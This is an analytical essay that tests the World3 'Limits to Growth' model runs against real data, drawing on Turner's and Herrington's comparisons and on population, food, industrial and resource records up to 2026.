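The value gap is 15/118, or 13 per cent. Over the last five years the model rose by 12 and the data by 4, so the rate gap is (12 − 4)/4, or 200 per cent. The squared differences are 0, 4, 49 and 225, which average 69.5. The square root of that is 8.3, and dividing it by the data's average of 110 gives an NRMSD of 8 per cent.

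Turner accepted a value gap of up to 20 per cent, a rate gap of up to 50 per cent and an NRMSD of up to 20 per cent. He thought these limits reflected the uncertainty in the data and the model. The example therefore passes on value and NRMSD but fails on rate. Herrington kept Turner's limits but advised readers not to treat them as strict cut-offs.

The tolerances are generous. World population grew from 3.7 billion in 1970 to 6.1 billion in 2000, or 1.7 per cent a year. A model with any steady growth rate between about 0.9 and 2.3 per cent would have passed the test on value.

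The NRMSD also responds slowly to a turning point. Suppose the data grow by 2 per cent a year for 25 years, and a model matches them exactly for 20 years and then falls by 3 per cent a year. By the end, the model is 22 per cent below the data and moving in the opposite direction, but its NRMSD is only 11 per cent, well within the tolerance.

The rate gap in this case is −236 per cent. A rate gap of −100 per cent means the model's output has stopped changing while the data still change, and anything lower means they are moving in opposite directions. This makes the rate gap the most useful of the three measures for detecting a forecast collapse that has not happened. It is also the least stable, because it divides by the change in the data, which may be close to zero.

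### Turner's comparison for 1970 to 2000

Turner used data from 1970 onward because Meadows and colleagues had set up the model with earlier data. He compared eight variables in the standard run, CT and the stabilized world run (SW) with public data, much of it from the United Nations. The table gives the value gap in 2000, followed by the rate gap, both in per cent. A range means he used more than one data series or estimate. For resources, a positive rate gap means the model's stock was shrinking faster than the real one.

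| Variable | Standard run | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0; +25 | 0; +10 | −25; −70 |
| Birth rate | +15; −15 | +5; 0 | −30; −75 |
| Death rate | +40; +70 | −10; +250 | 0; +130 |
| Food per head | −5; −30 | +100; +170 | +25; −70 |
| Industrial output per head | +5; +10 | +35; +65 | +10; −125 |
| Services per head | −5 to +30; +25 to +470 | +35 to +80; +360 to +1,970 | +45 to +90; +20 to +450 |
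| Resources left | −25 to −5; +80 to +415 | 0 to +30; −75 to −15 | −10 to +20; −65 to +15 |
| Persistent pollution | +15; +80 | −55; −155 | −55; −155 |

The standard run clearly fits the data best of the three. It passes the tests for both value and rate of change on population, births, food and industrial output, and on services if electricity use is the measure. The comprehensive technology (CT) run passes both tests only on population and births, and on resources if the higher estimate of fuels is right. The stabilized world (SW) run passes both only on resources, and only with that higher estimate. The standard run's normalized root mean square deviation (NRMSD) is also below 20 per cent for everything except the death rate.

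Turner concluded that the standard run was within the uncertainty of nearly all the data, in both size and rate of change. This is too favourable, because the rates of change for deaths, resources and pollution all fall outside the uncertainty, as does the rate for services if literacy is used to measure them.

The perfect score on population also doesn't show that the model had too many births and too many deaths, which roughly cancelled out. For example, 22 births and 9 deaths per 1,000 people, close to the real rates in 2000, give growth of 13 per 1,000. Raising births by 15 per cent and deaths by 40 per cent gives 25.3 and 12.6, so growth barely changes, at 12.7. In Turner's figures the errors cancel less completely, since by 2000 the run was adding people a quarter faster than the world was. He noted that the team had found similar compensating errors when it revised the model in 1992.

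The standard run does worse on non-renewable resources, the variable that ends its growth. Turner assumed that metals would not run short and counted only fuels. He put the original stock at between 60,000 and 150,000 exajoules (one exajoule is the energy in about 160 million barrels of oil). The lower figure leaves out most coal, on the assumption that environmental concerns would keep it in the ground, and the higher one is the middle of the range of estimates for coal. On these figures, between 76 and 91 per cent of the fuels were left in 2000. The standard run had about 5 per cent less left than the lower estimate, and it was using up its stock between 1.8 and 5 times as fast as the world was.

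Turner projected the lower estimate forward and found that extraction would start to take noticeably more capital in about 2030. This is much later than in the standard run, where industrial output per head falls from about 2015.

The standard run was also compared with weak alternatives. CT and SW both assume that the world cut its pollution and resource use per unit of output by three quarters in 1975, which was already known not to have happened. The comparison is therefore useful for confirming that the world did not change course, but it does not show where the old course leads.

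Turner did not include BAU2, which would have been a much stronger rival to the standard run. In 2000 it differs from the standard run only in having about 85 per cent of its resources left instead of 70. That is within his range for the real world, and BAU2 uses up its stock half as fast in percentage terms, which would have given it a rate gap of about −10 per cent on the lower estimate. BAU2 would therefore have passed on resources, where the standard run failed, and scored the same on everything else. If Turner's data favoured either cause of collapse, it was pollution rather than scarcity.

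### The updates of 2012 and 2014

Turner (2012), in *On the Cusp of Global Collapse?*, concluded that newer data still confirmed the standard run and warned that resource constraints could cause collapse by about 2015. Turner's 2014 paper repeats much of that analysis, with data up to 2010.

These updates add less new evidence than a full extra decade of data would. The industrial data ended in 2007, before the effects of the financial crisis, and the population figures from 2006 onwards were forecasts. Turner did not recalculate the scores because he expected only minor changes.

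The death rate had levelled off and the birth rate was still falling, so he expected population to peak somewhat higher than in the standard run. Carbon dioxide was rising more slowly than pollution in the run. Growth in industrial output per head was slowing, which he considered consistent with a peak in about 2015, but it would also be consistent with a peak fifteen or twenty years later, as in BAU2.

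Turner then looked for direct evidence that extraction was becoming more expensive. He used the energy return on investment, the energy that an oil producer obtains for each unit of energy spent on getting it. If machines in the oil industry use about as much energy per dollar of capital as machines elsewhere, then

extraction's share of capital ≈ 1 / energy return

Estimates of the energy return on oil ranged from 10 to 20, which means that obtaining the oil used between 5 and 10 per cent of the energy it produced. Turner assumed that about half of the world's conventional oil was gone. In World3, obtaining resources takes 10 per cent of capital when half of them are left. Turner concluded from this comparison that the mechanism behind the model's collapse was visible in the real world.

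This check was sensible because it tests a cause of the collapse and not just the curves that come before it. But the result only weakly supports the steep part of World3's extraction curve. The model already allocates 5 per cent of capital to extraction when resources are plentiful, so an estimated share of 5 to 10 per cent could mean a slight rise or none. The energy return would have to fall to 2 for extraction to take half of all capital, as it does in the model when 30 per cent of the resources are left. The estimates also cover only oil, while World3's stock includes every fuel and mineral.

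### Herrington's comparison

Herrington expected to confirm Turner's result with newer data. She took the model's output from the CD-ROM that came with the 2004 book, so she had exact numbers where earlier readers had only unlabelled graphs. Her data series ended between 2015 and 2020.

She scored ten variables. Eight were Turner's, and two were added in the 2004 version of the model. Those two were human welfare, which is modelled on the United Nations' Human Development Index, and the ecological footprint, which measures people's demands on the natural world. She improved the proxies where possible. For industrial output, she used both an index of industrial production and the world's investment in buildings and equipment.

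Herrington counted the variables on which each run was the closest fit. A run could count for a variable only if at least one proxy was within the tolerances on every measure. When several runs were about equally close, she counted all of them. BAU, the 2004 version of the standard run, was closest on four variables, BAU2 on six, CT on seven and SW on three. On two variables, no run was close enough.

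These counts add up to 22 for ten variables because of the ties. Her published gaps imply the following breakdown.

| Variables | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, pollution, resources | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Population, births, industrial output per head | – | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Services per head | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Human welfare | – | – | 1 | – | – |
| Food per head, ecological footprint | – | – | – | – | 2 |
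| Total | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Excluding the three variables on which all the runs tied, BAU scored 1, BAU2 3, CT 4 and SW 0. CT's lead over BAU2 comes entirely from human welfare, where CT's rate gap was −40 per cent and BAU2's was −62 per cent. For the level of welfare, all four runs were within 4 per cent of the data. Herrington warned that another year or two of data could change this result.

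CT and BAU2 are hard to separate because CT is the same run with fast technical progress added, and its new technologies take 20 years to come fully into use. Herrington reports that CT's pollution emissions fall by only 10 per cent between 2000 and 2020, and then by 48 per cent by 2040. CT's high score is therefore no evidence that technology has progressed as fast as CT assumes. The same problem affects SW, whose policies start in 2002 in this version and had little time to make a difference.

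The results left out of the count are probably the most informative. The rate gaps for food per head were −342 per cent for BAU, −279 for BAU2, −193 for CT and −275 for SW. Since the real food supply per head was rising slowly, these figures mean that food per head was falling in all four runs. The percentages are large because the actual change was small, but the difference in direction is clear.

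Because the NRMSD squares the differences, it also doesn't show whether a run was too high or too low. In Herrington's results, every run put deaths 6 to 15 per cent too high, food per head 10 to 15 per cent too low, and the ecological footprint 13 to 19 per cent too large. People were living longer, eating better and putting less pressure on nature than in any of the runs. Services, however, were lower in the data than in all four runs.

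### Why Herrington's result differs from Turner's

Herrington used later data, a later version of the model, different proxies and an additional run. To find out how much the model version mattered, she also scored the 1972 runs against her newer data and reported the results in her thesis. The second row shows her count of the results in Turner's 2014 paper.

| Closest fits among the 1972 runs | Standard run | CT | SW | None |
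|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrington, data available in 2019 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Turner, data to 2010 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The standard run therefore lost its lead even without the new version of the model. One important reason is that its curves had begun to level off while the real ones had not. Its rate gaps for industrial output per head were −94 and −87 per cent with the two proxies, so output had almost stopped growing in the run while the world's was still rising. The rate gap for food per head was −86 per cent.

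However, CT's narrow win in this rescoring is misleading. The 1972 version of CT overestimated food per head by 67 per cent, services by at least 60 per cent and industrial output by at least 66 per cent. The standard run was within 20 per cent on all three, and on population and births. A count of closest fits doesn't measure how far off a run is on the other variables, so a run with a few excellent matches and several terrible ones can score higher than one that is roughly right on most of them.

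In World3-03, BAU fitted the data more closely than the original standard run did. Herrington explains that BAU2 and CT fitted even better, so BAU was no longer the best fit. This explanation is plausible because the team had recalibrated World3-03 to data up to about 1990. The recalibration also made the comparison an easier test of World3-03 than of the 1972 model, since only the World3-03 values after about 1990 were forecasts. Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted the model itself.

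Turner and Herrington disagree less than they appear to. Turner compared the standard run with two runs that assumed sweeping changes in 1975, and the standard run fit the data much better. Herrington also compared it with BAU2, which assumes the same behaviour but more resources, and found that BAU2 fit better. Both results are consistent with a world that kept growing in roughly the same way as before but had more resources than the standard run assumes.

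### How choices about the data affect the scores

Many of the model's variables have no direct counterpart in the data, so the researchers had to choose a proxy and a starting level for each. These choices can determine whether a run passes.

Turner multiplied most of his series by a constant to match the model in 1970, and Herrington did the same for 1990 where the units differed. Scaling is unavoidable when the model measures pollution in its own units and the data are in parts per million. But it guarantees a perfect score in the starting year and a good one for some time afterwards, so the test covers only growth since then, not the level. Turner scaled births and deaths in 1955 because scaling them in 1970 would have hidden part of the model's error on deaths. When Herrington rescored the 1972 runs, she had data on health and education spending only from 2000, when the runs were already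 far apart. She placed the data somewhere between them, so only the slope can be used as evidence.

The result for pollution is sensitive to small changes in the baseline. Turner represented pollution by carbon dioxide and subtracted 300 parts per million, roughly the concentration in 1900, because he took the model to start with no pollution. The concentration was about 326 in 1970 and 370 in 2000, so the amount above the baseline grew 2.7-fold, and the standard run was 15 per cent too high. With a baseline of 297, the figure Herrington uses for 1900, the increase is 2.5-fold and the run is 23 per cent too high, which is outside the tolerance. With 280, the level before industrialisation, the increase is only twofold and the run is nearly 60 per cent too high.

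Herrington added a second proxy, the amount of plastic people throw away. Pollution in BAU was 20 per cent below the plastic series and 64 per cent above the carbon dioxide series, so whether the model has too much pollution or too little depends on the proxy. Both are reasonable choices, since plastic and carbon dioxide are persistent and widespread. Her rule required only one proxy to pass, so pollution counted as a match for all four runs.

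Herrington's proxies for services have a different weakness. World3 calculates services per person, but two of her three series measure spending on health and education as a share of the world's income. If income per head grows by 2 per cent a year and the share stays the same, spending per head rises by 22 per cent in ten years, but the proxy does not change. Herrington chose shares because the world in the model diverts money away from schools and hospitals, and a falling share would reveal that. This justifies looking at shares, but not comparing them with services per person. The third series, an index of years of schooling, does not have this problem. Services are the only variable on which BAU matched the data better than the other runs, and that result needs caution because of the weakness in the other two series.

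Fuel estimates are too uncertain to separate the runs. Turner wrote that his range included every run, although the standard run is slightly below it. Herrington reused his estimates along with a newer set, and in her results every run was between 15 per cent too low and 16 per cent too high, depending on the estimate. She also gave BAU and BAU2 the same resource curve because both start at 100 per cent in 1900, which appears to be a mistake. If two worlds use the same amount, the percentage remaining falls half as fast in the one that began with twice as much. With such a wide range of estimates, both runs might have matched the data anyway, but the comparison leaves out the main difference between them before 2000.

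Even small revisions can change the rate gap enough to move a run from clear failure to close agreement with the data, without any change in the model. For one of Herrington's industrial series, BAU2's rate gap was 240 per cent in her thesis and 5 per cent in the article published later the same year. The rate gaps for deaths shrank from about −105 per cent to between −6 and −12 per cent.

### How much a good match says about collapse

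Growth stops in both BAU2 and CT, the runs that fitted best, so Herrington expected it to stop in the real world within a decade or so. She left open whether a steep or a gentle decline would follow. In a summary for the Club of Rome, she wrote that industrial, agricultural and welfare growth would all halt in the near to medium term.

This doesn't follow from the scores, because industrial growth ends in all four runs she compared, including SW, where people stop it on purpose. Her conclusion would have been much the same whichever run had scored best. To test whether growth will stop, she needed at least one forecast in which it continues. Neither she nor Turner checked whether a simple extension of past trends would have fitted the data equally well.

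Herrington points out that several variables hardly diverge between the runs before 2020. Almost all of her data come from before then, so they are little help in predicting which of the later paths the world will take. For this reason she treats her results as preliminary. She also sees them as good news, because a world still close to SW could in principle switch to it.

The same difficulty arises in ecology, where researchers can test a model much faster than they can test a model of the whole world. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024) describes a test on 110 small experimental ecosystems, each with three to five interacting species. For every ecosystem, many very different sets of parameters fitted the data equally well, so the data could not establish how the species affected one another. Despite fitting the data, the models forecast poorly,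 and their predictions about the effects of intervening were ambiguous.

Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Think before you fit* that if data barely constrain a parameter, predictions beyond the range of those data can go wrong however well the model fits. World3 differs somewhat because Meadows and colleagues did not fit it statistically, and Turner's data came after the model, which makes his match more impressive than a fit to known data. But data from a period of growth cannot constrain the parameters that cause the collapse.

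Turner argues that the sectors of World3 constantly affect one another, so a serious flaw in one should cause mismatches in several others. Since most of the outputs match the data, he considers a fundamental flaw unlikely.

The argument works for the parts of the model that were already active, such as the growth of industry. But the links that end growth had hardly begun to act by 2000. Extraction costs had not yet risen in the model, and Turner calculated that pollution at its 2000 level lowers the model's life expectancy by only about 0.2 per cent. A large error in either link would therefore have had almost no effect on the rest of the model.

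A match on some variables doesn't show that a run is right about the others. The standard run and BAU2 assume different amounts of resources, so at least one of them must be wrong, yet they match on everything else in 2000. Similarly, population matched the data even though births and deaths were both wrong.

Turner called his comparison considerable but not complete confirmation of overshoot and collapse. He wrote that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or good evidence that the model's thresholds and damage curves are accurate. That evidence would include measurements of how much capital it takes to extract resources as deposits run down, and of how much damage pollution does at many times its 1970 level, which the world has not reached.

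## Population, births, deaths and food: the forecasts against the record to 2026

World population has passed the standard run's peak and is still growing. In the 1974 technical report, the run peaks at seven billion people in 2030. The actual population passed seven billion in 2010 and reached about 8.3 billion in July 2026. In the run, food per head starts to fall in about 2015 and the death rate starts to rise in about 2020, so the record of the last decade is a harder test than the years of growth that Turner and Herrington mostly assessed.

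The newest official population figures come from the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which the Division still listed as its flagship report in October 2026. An interim update, included in Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2026), changes only Togo's figures. The UN figures are estimates up to 2023 and projections after that. The births and deaths below come from StatisticsTimes' *world death and birth rate* (2025), which reproduces the UN series year by year. The 2026 population comes from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), and dividing births by the birth rate gives the population in earlier years.

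| | 1970 | 2000 | 2020 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, UN | 3.69 billion | 6.17 billion | 7.89 billion | 8.30 billion |
| Population, standard run | 3.5 billion | about 6 billion | 7 to 7.4 billion | 7 to 7.6 billion |
| Births per 1,000 people, UN | 33.6 | 22.0 | 17.1 | 16.0 |
| Births per 1,000 people, standard run | – | about 25 | starting to rise | rising |
| Deaths per 1,000 people, UN | 13.0 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
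| Deaths per 1,000 people, standard run | – | about 12 | starting to rise | rising |
| Life expectancy in years, UN | – | 64.9 (1995) | 70.9 | 73.3 (2024) |

The run's birth and death rates for 2000 are calculated from the percentage gaps Turner measured. Its population after 2000 is given as a range because the technical report gives a peak of seven billion, while the growth Turner read off the graph implies about 7.6 billion.

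### The death rate since 2020

In the standard run, the death rate starts to rise in about 2020 because people have less food and health care. The real death rate rose from 7.5 per 1,000 people in 2019 to 8.1 in 2020 and 8.8 in 2021. But the pandemic caused this rise, and Meadows and colleagues had deliberately left epidemics out of the model. By 2023 the rate had fallen to 7.6. The UN series contains a larger jump during China's famine, from 16.0 in 1958 to 18.1 in 1960, and that one was over by 1962.

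The crude death rate has not quite returned to its 2019 level, however, and the UN expects it to rise again after 2026, to 7.9 in 2030, 9.5 in 2050 and 12.1 in 2100. This rise resembles the turning point in the standard run, a few years late, but its cause is different: the population is ageing. Our World in Data explains that the crude death rate takes no account of age, so an older population has a higher rate even if people of each age are no more likely to die.

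In a population whose size and age structure stay constant, the rate depends only on how long people live:

deaths per 1,000 people = 1,000 / life expectancy

At the 2024 life expectancy of 73.3 years, a population of constant size and age structure would have 13.6 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The actual rate is little more than half of that because decades of growth have left the world with a large share of young people. As growth slows and the population ages, the death rate has to rise, even if everyone lives longer than their parents did.

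Life expectancy is therefore a much better test. It fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 during the pandemic and recovered to 73.3 by 2024, and the UN projects that it will reach 77.4 in 2054. Deaths of children under five, who would be among the first to suffer from shortages of food and medicine, fell below five million in 2023 for the first time on record. The crude death rate has risen slightly since 2019, but life expectancy has risen too, unlike in the standard run, where it falls as the death rate rises.

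According to Turner, births in the run also rise modestly from about 2020, because failing services make birth control harder to get. The real birth rate kept falling, from 17.7 per 1,000 people in 2019 to 16.3 in 2023.

### Food per head

In the 1974 report, food per head peaks in 2015 at the equivalent of 500 kg of grain a year, a little over twice the subsistence level. The real trend is harder to establish than the trend in deaths, because it depends on how food is measured. Turner used the calories available per person, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and found that the run was within about 5 per cent of the data in 2000. He also cites figures showing that grain production per head peaked in the 1980s, about three decades before the peak in the run. By 2000 it was only a few per cent above its 1970 level, while meat production per head had risen by about 40 per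 cent.

Calories are the better choice, but the FAO series measures food supplied, so it includes food that people throw away. It also excludes the grain that animals eat, which makes it an imperfect match for a model that measures all food in grain.

Turner's 2014 update extended the series to 2010, when the food supply was still growing slightly faster than the population. But he thought he could see the start of the standard run's farming crisis, in which farms lose the inputs they depend on. Higher oil prices had made fuel and fertiliser more expensive, and farmers were growing maize for ethanol on land that could have produced food. Turner also suggested that droughts, storms and fires in countries such as Russia and Australia might be early signs of pollution affecting harvests.

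These were real problems, but they raised the price of food without reducing the amount per person, which is the quantity that falls in the model. Food per person was still rising slowly in the last five years of Herrington's data, which end between 2015 and 2020. This is some evidence against a peak by 2015, but it cannot rule out a later decline.

Rising life expectancy does not rule out that food per head has already peaked. In World3's equations, a 10 per cent fall in food from 500 kg per person shortens life expectancy by only about 2 per cent. Food per head could therefore fall for years before the effect was visible in the death rate.

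### The date and height of the population peak

The standard run's population starts to fall in about 2030, so this part of the forecast is still open. But the UN expects about 133 million births in 2030. For deaths to stop population growth that year, they would have to match that number, which is twice the number of deaths in 2026 and almost twice the number in 2021, the worst year of the pandemic. After the peak, the run's population falls by about half a billion per decade. With the same number of births, this would take more than 180 million deaths a year.

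The forecast that population would peak in 2030 has almost certainly failed. Only a catastrophe could end population growth in four years, and nothing in the record to 2026 resembles the start of one.

The UN projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slowly to 10.2 billion in 2100, when deaths will exceed births by about 13 million a year. In World3's standard run, the population is smaller, but deaths exceed births by about 50 million a year.

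In its 2024 forecast, the UN put the probability that world population would peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent ten years earlier. It has also cut its figure for 2100 by about 700 million, partly because women in China and some other large countries are having fewer children than it had expected. Баюшкина (2026), in *Мир вошел в эпоху сокращения населения из-за падения рождаемости*, reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect population to peak earlier than the UN does, in about 2056, and think that world fertility has probably already fallen below the level needed to replace the population. If growth shrank evenly from its present 0.83 per cent a year to zero by 2056, population would peak at about 9.4 billion.

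The projected date when birth and death rates meet is unreliable, because small changes in the trend can move it by decades. In 2008 Turner extended the latest rates and found that they might meet in about 2030, give or take a decade, at a higher population than in the standard run. In the UN series, births exceeded deaths by 17.6 per 1,000 people in 1990 and by 13.5 in 2000. At that pace the gap would close in 2033, which could explain Turner's date. But the gap hardly narrowed between 2000 and 2012, and at that pace it would not close until late in the 22nd century. At the pace of 2012 to 2023, it would close in about 2047.

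Like the standard run, all these forecasts show population growth ending. But moving a forecast's peak closer to 2030 because births are falling does not make the standard run's explanation of why growth ends more accurate.

### A peak through births or through deaths

Population stops growing when births equal deaths, whether both rates are high or low. Suppose one world settles at 12.5 births and 12.5 deaths per 1,000 people a year, and another at 25 of each. Their populations could be the same size, but by the formula above, people live to 80 on average in the first world and to 40 in the second.

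In the standard run, as Meadows and colleagues describe it, population stops growing because hunger and failing health care push deaths up until they exceed births. In the UN projection, birth and death rates meet in 2084 at about 11.5 per 1,000 people, after decades in which people have fewer children and live longer.

Much of the world already fits the UN's version. By 2024, population had peaked in 63 countries and areas, including China, Germany, Japan and Russia, which together hold 28 per cent of the world's people. World fertility fell from 3.31 births per woman in 1990 to 2.25 in 2024, not far above the 2.1 needed to keep a population constant in the long run. It is below 1.4 in nearly a fifth of countries, including South Korea, Italy and Spain, where food and medicine have not run out.

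Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls, because past growth has produced so many young people. The number of women of childbearing age should rise from nearly 2.0 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. The UN attributes 1.4 billion people, or 79 per cent of the growth expected by 2054, to this momentum. It also explains why yearly births have fallen by less than a tenth since their peak in 2012.

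In 2000 the standard run already had too many births and too many deaths, errors that largely cancelled out in the total population. People were having fewer children and living longer than in the model, so the world was closer to a population peak caused by falling births than the match in total population suggested.

### What World3 assumed about families

World3 could in principle have produced a peak through falling births. Meadows and colleagues made fertility depend on how many children women could have without any birth control, how many they want, and how effective their birth control is. The equation combines them as a weighted average:

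births per woman = effectiveness × births wanted + (1 − effectiveness) × biological maximum

If women want 2.5 births each, could have 10, and have birth control that is 90 per cent effective, they have 3.25 on average (0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 10). Birth control here includes abortion and abstinence as well as contraception. Better services make it more effective, and industrial growth lowers the number of births women want.

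The model includes the process that is now slowing population growth, but in the standard run industry collapses before that process has gone far enough. In the 1974 report, industrial output per head peaks at about $375. At that level, with steady incomes, the model's equations give a desired family size of about two and a half children. People have more children than that, partly to allow for some who may die and partly because birth control fails. Fertility is therefore still above replacement when resource shortages begin to shrink the economy.

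Whether population in World3 peaks through falling births or rising deaths depends on whether families become small before resources become scarce. A world with more resources, or one in which families shrank at a lower income, could peak through falling births. Families do seem to have shrunk at a lower income than the model assumed. Turner found that industrial output per head in the run was only about 5 per cent above the data in 2000, but the birth rate was 15 per cent too high. This suggests that births respond to industrial growth more strongly than the team assumed, or that something else, such as schooling or government policy, also reduced them.

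The team also underestimated how small families could become. In the model, even the richest people with steady incomes want 2.0 children. Meadows and colleagues thought the desired number of children in rich countries would rise with income, since surveys showed that the highest earners wanted slightly larger families. Each generation is about 95 per cent as large as the one before at two children per woman, but only two-thirds as large at 1.4. World3 can represent a population that levels off because people choose small families, but it cannot properly represent the rapid decline that several countries now face.

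This mistake was reasonable in 1972, when there was little experience of such low fertility. It matters because it means the model's population can fall steeply only if deaths rise.

### How much the model got right

The best argument for World3 is that the team expected population growth to slow even though it was then close to its fastest on record. Population was growing by 2.1 per cent a year in 1970. At that rate, there would have been about 6.8 billion people in 2000 and 11.7 billion in 2026. The standard run's figure for 2000 was within about 3 per cent of the UN's, and its figure for 2026 is only 8 to 16 per cent too low.

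The team was also right about momentum. It wrote that a population can keep growing for as long as 70 years after fertility falls below replacement. World fertility is now close to replacement, and the UN projects that population will peak in the mid-2080s, about 60 years away. The model also had the right direction for the link between industrial growth and smaller families, but made the link too weak.

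But these successes concern the growth phase. They depend on how families and age groups behave, so a model with no limit on resources could get all of them right. The forecasts that do depend on limits are that food per person falls, lives become shorter and population peaks in about 2030. The limited evidence on food is against the first forecast, and longer lives and continued population growth contradict the other two.

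A defender could reply that the collapse is late. In BAU2, which assumes twice the resources, industry does not decline until the 2030s and population peaks later still, so the demographic record to 2026 cannot count against that run in the same way. The UN projection is not evidence against it either, because UN demographers project births, deaths and migration mainly from past trends and have no equation by which a shortage of food or fuel could raise the death rate.

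The risk would probably be greatest in the countries still growing fastest. The UN expects the populations of nine countries and areas, including Niger, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to double between 2024 and 2054. Fertility in these three is still at least four births per woman, and their growth depends on food supplies and health care keeping pace. If they don't keep pace, a great many people could die without world population peaking. World3 could not show this because it treats the world as a single average population.

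## Industrial output, resources and pollution: the forecasts against the record to 2026

In the standard run, industry declines before population does. Industrial output per head peaks in about 2015, because extracting resources takes more and more of the capital that would otherwise produce goods. Actual industrial output kept growing after that date, which is strong evidence against the standard run but much weaker evidence against BAU2, in which industry grows into the 2030s before pollution brings it down.

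### Industry since 2015

The closest measure of World3's industrial output is manufacturing value added, which is what factories produce minus the materials and services they buy. It excludes mining, which suits the comparison because capital used for extraction adds nothing to industrial output in World3 either. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*, manufacturing value added per person rose from $1,657 in 2015 to $1,956 in 2025 at constant 2020 prices, an increase of 18.1 per cent, or 1.7 per cent a year. In the standard run, industrial output per person grows by about 1.1 per cent a year between 1970 and its peak. Manufacturing therefore grew faster from 2015 to 2025, when the standard run shows industrial output falling, than the model's output did before its peak.

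Two figures ten years apart could miss a peak between them, but other UN figures make one unlikely. SUFE's *New Report Tracks Advances and Gaps in Industry-Related SDG 9 Targets*, citing the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, gives a record of $1,936 per person, though at 2015 prices. The pandemic interrupted growth, but total manufacturing rebounded by 8.9 per cent in 2021. It grew by 2.9 per cent in 2024, according to the United Nations' *International Yearbook of Industrial Statistics 2025* (2025), and by 2.7 per cent in 2025, while world population was growing by less than 1 per cent a year.

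Value added at constant prices also rises when goods improve without using more material, as when a better phone contains no more copper. Industrial output in World3 is closer to a physical quantity, since resource use depends on it. But energy use, which is physical, grew too. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (EJ), 1.7 per cent more than in 2024. Population grew more slowly, so energy use per person was still rising.

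The world average hides large regional differences. Over the decade, manufacturing per head rose by 47.9 per cent in Central and Southern Asia and fell by 16.7 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. A worldwide shortage of resources is unlikely to have caused this fall, because manufacturing per head grew elsewhere.

The Strait of Hormuz, a critical route for oil and gas, closed in late February 2026 during the US-Israeli war with Iran, disrupting fuel supplies. The World Trade Organization still expected the world economy to grow by 2.6 per cent that year, according to Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026). Goods trade volume was 3.5 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, helped by spending on semiconductors and data centres. The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* projected trade growth of 4.6 per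 cent over the year. Trade is only an indirect sign of industrial output, but it would hardly grow like this if industry were collapsing. The fuel disruption is weak evidence about resource depletion because it was caused by a war.

### Turner's date and Quiggin's challenge

Turner was firmer about the date than Meadows and colleagues had been. The abstract of his 2014 paper puts the "general onset of collapse" at about 2015, when industrial output per head "begins a sharp decline". He wrote that the early stages could come within a decade or might even be under way, and that preparing for a collapse could be more important than trying to avoid one.

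Turner suspected that the financial crisis of 2008 was an early sign of collapse. He accepted that excessive debt was the immediate cause, and World3 does not include finance. But banks had assumed in their models that few borrowers would default at the same time. Turner suggested that rising oil prices could explain why so many did, since more expensive fuel affects every household at once. Oil may well have made the crisis worse. If the crisis had been the first stage of a collapse, however, it should have led to a lasting decline. Instead, manufacturing output per person went on to reach new records.

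In September 2014 the Australian economist John Quiggin discussed the paper in a blog post called *Is global collapse imminent?*. He thought Turner was making "a pretty big call", since 2015 was less than four months away. He asked whether any reader would back Turner by predicting that world industrial output per head would fall by 5 per cent or more in about 2015 and then trend sharply downward. Quiggin promised to admit he was wrong if output was falling and oil prices were soaring by 2016, as Turner's forecast implied. He reposted the challenge a year later.

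Several readers objected. One thought it "pretty reprehensible" to play "gotchas" with figures from forty years earlier, and compared it to mocking climate scientists who cannot name the exact date when Arctic sea ice will disappear. This reader added that economists had not foreseen the financial crisis five years ahead. The date also came from the 1972 model, not from Turner, who had only compared the model with data. Another reader argued that Turner meant the start of a long downturn, with the full collapse much later in the century. Quiggin replied by quoting Turner's words about a sharp decline.

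The readers were right that nobody should hold World3 to a single year, but Quiggin was challenging Turner, who had taken the date from the run and used it in 2014 to warn of an imminent collapse. Quiggin did not have to admit he was wrong. If output per head had fallen by 5 per cent in 2015 and by 1 per cent a year after that, it would have been 14 per cent below its 2015 level by 2025. It was actually 18 per cent above that level. Oil prices fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2016.

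The standard run fails even with a generous allowance for timing, because industry was still growing ten years after the forecast peak. The team itself said that its optimistic assumptions should make the model's peak too late rather than too early. The data do not yet contradict BAU2, or the run in which Turner made extraction cheaper and so delayed industry's decline until about 2030.

Quiggin also disagreed with Turner about the effects of scarce oil. He argued that the sooner oil production peaks, the better for the climate. He considered catastrophic collapse from climate change a serious risk, though unlikely within 10 to 15 years.

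### Reserves and ultimate resources

If the standard run has the right mechanism but assumes too small a stock of extractable resources, the collapse will still happen, but later than forecast, with a delay that depends on the actual size of the stock.

The reserves in the 1972 table cover only deposits that companies had found and could mine at a profit. The ultimate resource is much larger, because it covers everything originally in the ground that people could extract by any method over the model's 200 years. In his 2008 comparison, Turner left out the traces of metal spread through ordinary rock, because extracting them would take prohibitive amounts of money, energy and water.

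A material's static reserve life is its reserves divided by yearly use, which the reserve table in the 1972 book lists in its column for constant use. This figure is a poor guide to when the material will run out. A company has little reason to pay now to find ore it will not mine for fifty years, so the figure often stays at a few decades regardless of how much is in the ground. The table below shows this for two metals and oil. Its first column comes from the 1972 table.

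| | Life of 1970 reserves at 1970 use | Used from 1970 to 2025, as a multiple of 1970 reserves | Life of recent reserves at recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 36 years | at least 1.5 | about 40 years |
| Zinc | 23 years | at least 2.4 | about 20 years |
| Oil | 31 years | at least 1.8 | about 45 years |

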